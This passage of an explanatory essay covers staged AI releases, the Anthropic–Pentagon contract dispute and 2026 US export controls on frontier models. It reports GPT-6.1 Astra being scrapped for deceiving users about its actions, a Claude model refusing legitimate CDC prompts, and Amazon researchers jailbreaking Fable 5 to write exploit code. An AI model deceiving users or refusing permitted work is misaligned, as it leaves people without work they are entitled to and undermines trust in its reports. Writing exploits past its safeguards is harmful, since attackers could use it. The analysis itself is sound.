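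Withholding the last version of GPT-2 was also becoming less useful. Students at Brown University published a similar model in August, partly to show that they could. A student at the Technical University of Munich planned to do the same but changed his mind after talking to researchers. OpenAI concluded that motivated people could reproduce GPT-2 anyway.

People still disagree about whether the caution was sensible. In its 2025 post, OpenAI cited the original decision as an example of the "outsized caution" it applied because it had expected AI to advance in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2, according to Fortune (2025). He argued that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared what it learned at each stage, much as it says it does now, according to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead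 Accuses The Company*.

Brundage helped write the 2019 report, so he was defending his own work, but he is right about the procedure. It is harder to say whether nine months was too long. The lack of visible misuse does not prove that it was, because OpenAI could not have known the outcome in February, and the delay produced better detectors and the Cornell results.

### The GPT-3 waiting list

With GPT-3, OpenAI instead increased the number of users in stages. It kept the model on hosted servers and opened a private beta in June 2020, with a waiting list and limits on how much text each customer could generate and how fast they could send requests. It also reviewed customers' applications before they launched.

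By March 2021 the API beta had grown to tens of thousands of app builders and more than 300 applications, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 300,000 hours to read one day's output, so OpenAI could monitor most of it only with software. Its filter classified text as safe, sensitive or unsafe, and OpenAI set it to err on the side of caution, which meant more false alarms.

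OpenAI ended the GPT-3 waiting list on 18 November 2021, after 17 months. It said that progress with safeguards had made this possible, and later that it had become more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* reports that app builders in some countries, including Cuba, Iran and Russia, still could not sign up. James Kobielus, an analyst, liked the safeguards but asked how OpenAI chose the list of countries and who could change it.

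OpenAI also continued to prohibit adult content after opening the API to almost everyone, explaining that its system could not yet reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones. It said it intended to allow some of the prohibited uses as its filters improved.

### How developers stage a launch now

A developer that hosts its model can combine several methods:

- *Invitation lists* let it choose the first users, or at least how many there are.
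- *Usage limits* restrict how much one account can do, which makes spam slower to produce. OpenAI found that its limits also helped honest customers control their spending.
- *Paid tiers* keep numbers down, though the first users are then the people willing to pay.
- *Regional launches* leave time for local law, or for problems to show up in one country first.
- *Later features* let the developer release a product before it can do the riskiest things.

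A developer can update or shut down a hosted model with little disruption while only selected customers use it, according to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), which recommends no particular schedule for widening access. Governments may also influence the first stage, as when OpenAI initially limited access to GPT-5.6 at the US government's request.

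OpenAI used most of these methods for Dots, which it launched on 29 September 2026. A Dot has its own computer and acts through apps that its owner connects, so it can take wrong actions as well as give wrong answers. At first, using a Dot on a personal account required ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. Sam Altman told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that OpenAI limited the rollout because Dots use a lot of computing power and because doing so would help the company and its customers learn how people use them.

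OpenAI was also cautious about which model Dots used. The day before the launch, it announced that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because that model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Dots used the earlier GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). OpenAI also included a separate check before a Dot acts from the start, as *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes.

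By 20 November OpenAI was testing Dots on its $20 Plus plan, according to *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (Dent, 2026). On 2 December OpenAI opened them to Plus subscribers worldwide, including those in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, where regulatory approvals had delayed the launch. Only US subscribers can have a Dot buy things, and they have to approve each purchase. OpenAI also added a screen where users can watch, stop or redirect a Dot's work.

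It plans to give Dots their own email addresses and let them join meetings later. That order seems sensible, because an assistant with an email address may receive messages from strangers, some of whom will try to give it instructions.

OpenAI said that more efficient models had made the December expansion possible, so the price of computing had been one of the limits on access, and perhaps the main one. A shortage of computing power temporarily limits how many people can use a new product, and therefore how much damage it can do. But the developer learns nothing about the product's safety from its becoming cheaper to run. OpenAI may not have learned much about later customers from the early ones either, since someone who pays $100 a month for an assistant probably uses it differently from someone who gets it with a $20 plan.

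### The argument over gradual deployment

OpenAI calls its general approach iterative deployment. It argues that AI is improving in steps small enough for a developer to learn from the current system how to make the next one safe, and that society meanwhile has time to understand the technology and adapt to it.

OpenAI has good evidence that use reveals problems that testing misses. Its customers misused GPT-3 in ways it had not predicted and could hardly have discovered in a laboratory. In 2026, limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI then paused access, improved the tests and safeguards, and restored limited access, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

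Mowshowitz supports the approach for current models, with proper precautions, but doubts that the steps will always be small. If a new model can do something very different from the last one, the old safeguards may stop working just when a failure would do more damage. He also objects that a release has effects beyond its users. ChatGPT set off a surge of spending on AI, and OpenAI could not have prevented that by watching what its users typed. A smaller first stage might not have helped much, because competitors only need to see that a product works.

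Other people also bear some of the risk while the developer learns from a staged release. ConductAtlas points out that iterative deployment deliberately makes users part of how OpenAI finds safety problems, and that OpenAI's description of the method gives no safety threshold for the first release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework partly fills that gap for dangers such as biological weapons, but it would not set an acceptable number of mistaken refund requests. Some of the risk falls on people who, unlike subscribers, cannot opt out, such as a shop assistant who has to deal with a Dot's requests.

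OpenAI widened public access to GPT-2, GPT-3 and Dots at every stage described here. It scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra before a public release, and it paused the long-task model while its own staff were using it. Withdrawing a popular product is much harder, because customers have paid for it and built their work around it. In 2025 OpenAI said it might respond to unacceptable risks by limiting a model to trusted users, or by releasing only the tools and technologies the model had developed.

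Mowshowitz argues that gradual deployment is worthwhile only if the developer uses it partly to find out when to stop. A developer could make this more likely by setting a limit before each stage. For Dots, it might decide to halt the expansion if more than ten users in 100,000 reported a purchase they had not approved. Managers could still overrule the limit, but they would have to explain why the number they chose before the launch no longer applied.

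## The developer's own part: general tools, custom work and military customers

Staged launches suit products with millions of users whom the developer never meets. A developer working with one large customer, such as a bank or an army, may know exactly what the product is for, because its own engineers helped build it. The fourth of Google's 2018 factors, the nature of the company's involvement, covers this difference.

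### From a general tool to a custom system

If a border agency wanted help with asylum applications, a developer could provide it at any of the three levels of involvement that Google listed.

| | General tool | Integration | Custom system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work | Officers use the same chat service as everyone else | Engineers connect a model to the agency's files | Engineers train a model on past decisions to predict which applicants are lying |
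| What the developer knows | Who pays, and perhaps what officers type | Which files the model reads and what it does with them | The purpose, the data and how often the system was wrong in tests |
| What it can control | It can block some requests or close the account | It can limit what the model reads and does | It can decide what the system does, or refuse to build it |
| Its responsibility | Small, until it learns of a harmful use | Shared with the agency, for the design | Large, because it made the system for this purpose |

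As a developer becomes more involved in a project, it usually knows more about the intended use. Its responsibility also grows, because it cannot claim ignorance of a purpose it designed for. Its control does not always grow with its involvement. A developer can close a hosted chat account within minutes, but if it installs a custom system on an agency's own computers, it may never find out how the system is used. In that case, it has the most control before it signs the contract.

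Judging companies by their involvement also gives them a reason to be less involved. A developer that sells through a contractor can say that it supplied only a general tool and that the contractor did the rest. That may be true, but the developer may also have chosen the arrangement under which it learns least about how the tool is used.

### IBM's fever checks and Microsoft's cloud

IBM told Reuters that it had refused to customise face recognition for fever checks. Because this was custom work, the ethics board knew exactly what the system was for and could compare it with people doing the same checks by hand. A supplier of a general image service might not have known about the fever checks, in which case it could not have made that comparison.

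The refusal also affected only one client, which still had a workable alternative. IBM's later decision to discontinue face recognition affected every customer, whatever they used it for.

Microsoft's dispute over an Israeli military unit was mainly about infrastructure. In May 2025 the company said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. In August The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Microsoft opened a second review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

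Smith said that Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. He said that the reviewers had relied on the company's own records, such as accounts and internal messages, and had not looked at the customer's stored data, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. Microsoft therefore had some of the evidence in its files but acted only after journalists had published their own evidence.

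Storage is such a general product that providing it would put Microsoft at the low end of the scale. But The Guardian also reported that the company's engineers had helped the unit set up a separate, secured area of the cloud. That is closer to integration, which makes it harder for Microsoft to say it was only renting out space.

Microsoft withdrew specific services but kept its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity. The direct effect was probably modest, since The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data and planned to use Amazon's cloud. A customer can replace storage more easily than a system that a supplier has spent two years building around its needs, so the supplier of such a system has more influence and does more damage if it withdraws suddenly.

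### Tailored terms for governments

AI developers try to settle these questions in the contract. Some write separate terms for governments, because a government may have good reasons to do things that the usage policy forbids for everyone else, such as analysing a foreign army's messages.

Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, in the version current in late 2025, let the company adjust its restrictions to an agency's mission and legal powers if it judged the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. It considered five things:

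- whether its models suited the proposed use;
- the agency's legal authority;
- the agency's willingness to keep talking to Anthropic;
- the safeguards against misuse and mistakes;
- how much independent and democratic oversight the agency faced.

The last two items would let Anthropic treat two agencies differently even if they wanted the same software. An intelligence service that answers to a parliament might qualify when one that answers only to a president would not. Anthropic gave foreign intelligence analysis by carefully selected agencies as its example of a permitted use. It said it still banned disinformation, designing or using weapons, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious hacking.

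Anthropic's military terms were looser by January 2026. They allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Perhaps Anthropic did not consider lawful military hacking "malicious", or it had negotiated new terms. Either way, someone who read only the public page would have had a poor idea of what the Pentagon could do with Claude.

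Since November 2026, OpenAI has required its approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses. Approved customers must still preserve human judgment and accountability in high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, and must not use the tools for mass domestic surveillance or to evade legal obligations and oversight. OpenAI's general policy bans developing, buying or using weapons, even conventional ones, so both an arms manufacturer and a government customer would need an exception.

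Google has had fewer published limits since its 2025 revision, and according to Turner, the former Google DeepMind researcher, its 2026 Pentagon contract permits any lawful use. Google still promises to consider whether work is bespoke, which gives it a reason to examine a custom targeting system more closely than a chat subscription. But a customer cannot tell from that promise whether Google would refuse to build such a system.

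### Anthropic's two exceptions

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to integrate AI across the department.

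Anthropic had little control over its models once it had delivered them to the Pentagon or to a large defence contractor. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model in use. A monitoring system gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores. The federal court for the Northern District of California called the usage restrictions "a purely contractual limit", and Anthropic would probably not have known if an officer had broken them.

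In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, the restrictions on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding.

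Anthropic thought Claude was not reliable enough to direct autonomous weapons, given what a mistake could do. Its main objection to surveillance of Americans was that AI made things possible that existing law had not been written to address, though it also worried that Claude might collect more information than a user intended. Better models could remove the objection to weapons, but they would make the main objection to surveillance more serious because they could be used to watch more people.

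Negotiations continued through the winter. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led them for the Pentagon, later said that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time to request an exception. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but Michael took the proposal as a demand for a place in the chain of command. A commander would understandably not want to call a software company for an exception during an attack.

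On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the "any lawful use" term go into every contract for AI services. In another dispute, Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic gave the court media reports that identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January and the contractor as Palantir. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

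Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

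Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access requested. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence.

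### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon made the designation formal on 3 March under two laws. Anthropic had to challenge it in two different courts, because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sole authority to review decisions under one of the laws. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
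| Law | Section 3252, which began as a 2010 provision | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September, by two votes to one |
| On free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
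| On notice | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | A hearing afterwards was enough |

In March, Judge Rita Lin in California provisionally blocked the government's measures. In August she ruled that Anthropic was not a saboteur of the kind Section 3252 covers, and that the law gave Hegseth no power to make contractors boycott the company. She also found that the Pentagon had not explained which milder measures it had considered. The Pentagon had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but when the evidence showed that Anthropic did not have the access to do this, it warned instead of a corrupted update.

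Lin's finding of retaliation relies heavily on Michael's memorandum of 2 March, which sets out the Pentagon's reasons. In it, Michael described the risk rising as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Two days later, he emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." An official who expected sabotage would be unlikely to write that.

The appeals court took a different view of the dispute and had already refused in April to suspend the designation while it heard the case. It weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage military AI supplies during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

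The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic shapes what Claude will and won't do each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever, so the lack of a remote off switch did not settle the matter. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

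An earlier incident gives that concern some support. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and no one suggested bad faith. But the incident shows that a restriction designed for the public can obstruct a government user with a proper purpose. It is also a good argument for tailored government models, which the Pentagon already had.

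Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it meant deliberate subversion and deceit. In her view, the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and risking a designation.

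The rulings disagree about motive, but they do not formally contradict each other on what the laws mean, because the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Lin's evidence about motive is strong, since the government complained about Anthropic's publicity in its documents, including a memorandum. But the government also wrote in that memorandum that the risk had already increased when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law. The majority could reasonably think the dispute was mainly about those terms, though this explains the refusal to buy Claude better than it explains the public threats.

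### What the designations reached

During the California case, the Justice Department described limits to the Section 3252 designation that Hegseth had not mentioned in his announcement. As the law firm Wiley reports in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a military system, though the Pentagon might forbid that by other means. The government distinguished, much as Google does, between a general tool that helps an engineer and a component for which Anthropic is a formal subcontractor.

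Customers had reacted before these limits were clear. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to another company's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The disputed agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, so the penalty could have been many times larger than the business Anthropic risked by refusing.

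Meanwhile, other parts of the government wanted Anthropic's newest model. After the company announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it held talks with White House officials about working together, and the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying the model, according to news reports cited in Lin's order. An official could consistently want Mythos for finding software flaws and not want Claude in a weapon. Wanting Mythos is harder to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic would sabotage its own products.

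Lin's ruling and the designation under the 2018 law both remain in effect. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argues that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) supports Anthropic on the statute, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

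The court had not decided on the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, which is a small basis for a forecast. The case also matters to companies well beyond AI. CCIA, a trade association for the computer and communications industry, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

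### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI said the next day that it had accepted use for all lawful purposes but had red lines against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The first two look almost the same as Anthropic's.

The contract language that OpenAI released was weaker than this summary. It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy required human control. Anthropic wanted a ban that applied even where the law allowed such weapons. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a statement that the system would not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of Americans.

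OpenAI relied more on technical control. It said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep its own safety systems and involve staff with security clearances. In an internal memo quoted in the Northern District of California case, Amodei dismissed the agreed safety layer as "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just taken a contract from his company, but he was right that outsiders could not check how the layer would work on secret tasks.

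| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful uses in general | Allowed, with two exceptions | Allowed |
| Autonomous weapons | No use, whatever the law permits | No independent direction where existing rules require human control |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans, after the amendment |
| Technical control after delivery | None over models already in use | Cloud operation and OpenAI's own safety systems |

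This makes the Pentagon's choice look odd. It said it feared a supplier that could interfere with a model during an operation, yet OpenAI seems to have kept more ways to do so than Anthropic had. The Pentagon apparently cared more about who had the final say under the contract. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" at the appeal hearing in May. A customer may accept a technical safeguard from a supplier it trusts even if it would fear the same safeguard from another.

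Some OpenAI and Google employees disagreed with their companies' willingness to replace Anthropic, or at least with Anthropic's punishment. A group of them, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court.

### Who should set the limits

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief for the government in the appeal, accepts that a company may refuse to sell to the military. He objects to a supplier that becomes embedded in military systems and then keeps "a private veto over lawful operations".

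The democratic argument against letting suppliers restrict military uses is strong. Voters can remove a president and members of Congress but not the head of Anthropic. Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and they can change the rules for everyone at once. If a dozen suppliers each banned two uses, commanders would have to follow 24 private rules as well as the law, and the companies might interpret their own rules differently in a crisis. A supplier with different politics could use the same freedom to forbid uses that Anthropic's supporters value.

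A product can be unfit for military operations even though the government has authority over them. An engine maker can refuse to approve its engine for an altitude at which it stalls without claiming to decide where the air force flies. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons largely because it considered its models unfit for them. The Pentagon also tests models and may know far more about combat, but the developer has seen how its models fail in many other settings.

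The objection to mass surveillance is more political. An agency might lawfully buy phone locations, shopping records and public posts, then use a model to combine them into a daily account of where each of a million people went. Anthropic thinks the law did not anticipate this. The government can fairly reply that Congress should fix the law, but Anthropic can answer that it need not help in the meantime, just as a printer may turn down a lawful pamphlet it finds repellent.

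A developer's refusal constrains the government less if the government can buy the same thing elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers to choose from. If he did, the refusal forced the Pentagon into a difficult transition but did not decide national policy. A refusal by the only company that could supply a capability the military needed would be much closer to the veto that Thayer describes, and the case for letting elected officials override it would be stronger.

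The government's alternatives also weaken the case for the designation. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals court that a government that distrusts a model can simply stop buying it. The majority replied that Claude was also inside contractors' systems, and that Hegseth could end all use of it without investigating each one. This is a fair reason to remove Claude from military systems quickly, but it does not justify the wider boycott that Hegseth first announced, which Lin struck down.

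Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A contract could require such help. It could also set restrictions before integration begins, fix a notice period for new restrictions, and require the supplier to continue service while the customer switches. The Pentagon would then know in advance what it could not do with the product, and the supplier could still leave, but not in the middle of an operation.

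## When governments take part in the release decision

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over the terms on which the government would buy its models. In June 2026 the US government also began to influence whether Anthropic and OpenAI could offer their models to anyone else, although Congress had passed no licensing law for AI.

| 2026 | What happened | Legal power | Who chose the users |
|---|---|---|---|
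| 2 June | President Trump invited developers to give the government early access | None that compels a developer | Developers and officials, jointly |
| 12 June | Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline | Export controls | The Commerce Department barred foreigners, and Anthropic then shut out everyone |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 returned for some US organisations | An exemption from those controls | The government approved them |
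| 26 June | OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers | None, only a request | The administration approved them, according to press reports |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored both models | Commerce had lifted the controls | Anthropic for Fable 5, and Anthropic with the government for Mythos 5 |

### The order of 2 June

Officials had worried more about hacking since April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Trump postponed an order on the subject in May and signed a milder one on 2 June. The final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

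In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would use these tests to decide whether a model was a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early.

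Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) describes them as a review before public release. The order does not limit how long those partners can have the model to themselves. A developer could show officials a model on 1 September, give it to a few banks and hospitals on 1 October and open it to the public in December without departing from the order.

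The order also rules out using its section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that Trump could not have imposed licensing this way anyway, because the order invokes no statute that would allow it. Formally, developers could still decide whether to show the government a model and when to release it.

### The export controls of 12 June

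Ten days later, Anthropic received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, anywhere in the world. This included its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

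Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal powers in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Commerce can use such a letter to impose a requirement on one company immediately, without the public consultation it would need for a general rule.

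Commerce was extending export law to cover models themselves and their remote use. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration had abandoned, covered model weights but not models themselves. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, they receive an answer, but the weights stay on Anthropic's computers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cover foreign remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked this power.

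Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* on the legal site Lawfare, found the legal basis plausible but thought it depended on what Commerce was trying to control. The weights fit export law best. But a rule limited to the weights would not affect ordinary customers, and it might lock out foreign researchers whom Anthropic needed to fix its safeguards. Some of the model's answers, such as working attack code, might also count as controlled technology, but that would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers.

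An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also expresses doubt that the export regulations fit. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

### The dispute over the evidence

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The public learned the administration's case mainly from David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's chief adviser on AI. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon operable. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly turned to export controls when the company refused.

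The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models.

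If those results are right, the marginal risk of this jailbreak was close to zero, because anyone could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk beyond those posed by other public models. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action.

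A flaw in a filter can matter even if it has let through only harmless material, because a more skilled attacker may be able to use it to get dangerous material through. Britain's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable, which was a better reason for concern than Amazon's finding. To settle the question, officials would have had to test the safeguards on the most dangerous tasks. Anthropic says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Officials may have had secret evidence, but Anthropic said when it shut the models down that they had given it only a verbal account of one narrow technique.

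Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities. Hegseth, whose department was already fighting Anthropic in court, publicly celebrated the action. This makes the directive harder to see as a neutral safety measure, although Amazon's report concerned only Fable, which gave the government some reason to treat that model differently.

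In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, developers would have to stop releasing frontier models. But it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

### Two limited releases on 26 June

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed offline. The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

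The government had therefore allowed the version with fewer safeguards to return before the one with more. This makes sense if officials cared more about who used the model than about what it would refuse to do, since they could check a short list of organisations but not the public.

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models the same day. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said it was limiting the preview at the government's request to a few partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That could mean officials had only seen the list, but O'Brien reports that the administration had approved the roughly 20 customers, and The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) says it had approved each one individually. OpenAI did not name the partners at the time, so outsiders could not see which kinds of organisation had been favoured.

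OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company cooperated because it thought doing so was the best way to reach a general launch within weeks.

OpenAI also had its own reason for a phased release. Sol had not reached the Critical threshold for hacking in the company's Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI was unsure what people might do by combining it with other tools. Sam Altman wrote the same day that OpenAI had been planning an open launch, so the company probably would not have limited the release to a list of 20 customers out of its own caution. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

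### The price of getting Fable 5 back

Commerce lifted its controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026) in Fortune.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so programmers lost some help with work that Anthropic considered routine and that competing models would still do.

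Anthropic also promised the government more early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work with government testers, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing and research. Some of this was not new, since Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years. But with its two most capable models offline, requests for more cooperation would have been hard to refuse.

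Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much work it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily other people can find it.

Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things. If Commerce had adopted such a scale before June, it would have had to explain why a low score justified a worldwide ban. Setting the minimum score for government action would still be a political decision.

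### A licensing system in practice

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), another Lawfare analysis, refers in its title to a "de facto" licensing system. Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, had made the full argument in August in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that together the steps let the president determine what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 voluntarily, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

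Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He objects to secret power without clear limits. He imagines, for example, officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democrats. He presents no evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect without published criteria or a list of partners.

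Critics on the right made similar arguments. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called the Fable directive the preclearance regime that Trump's order had disclaimed. A post in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says its author predicted this when Trump signed the order.

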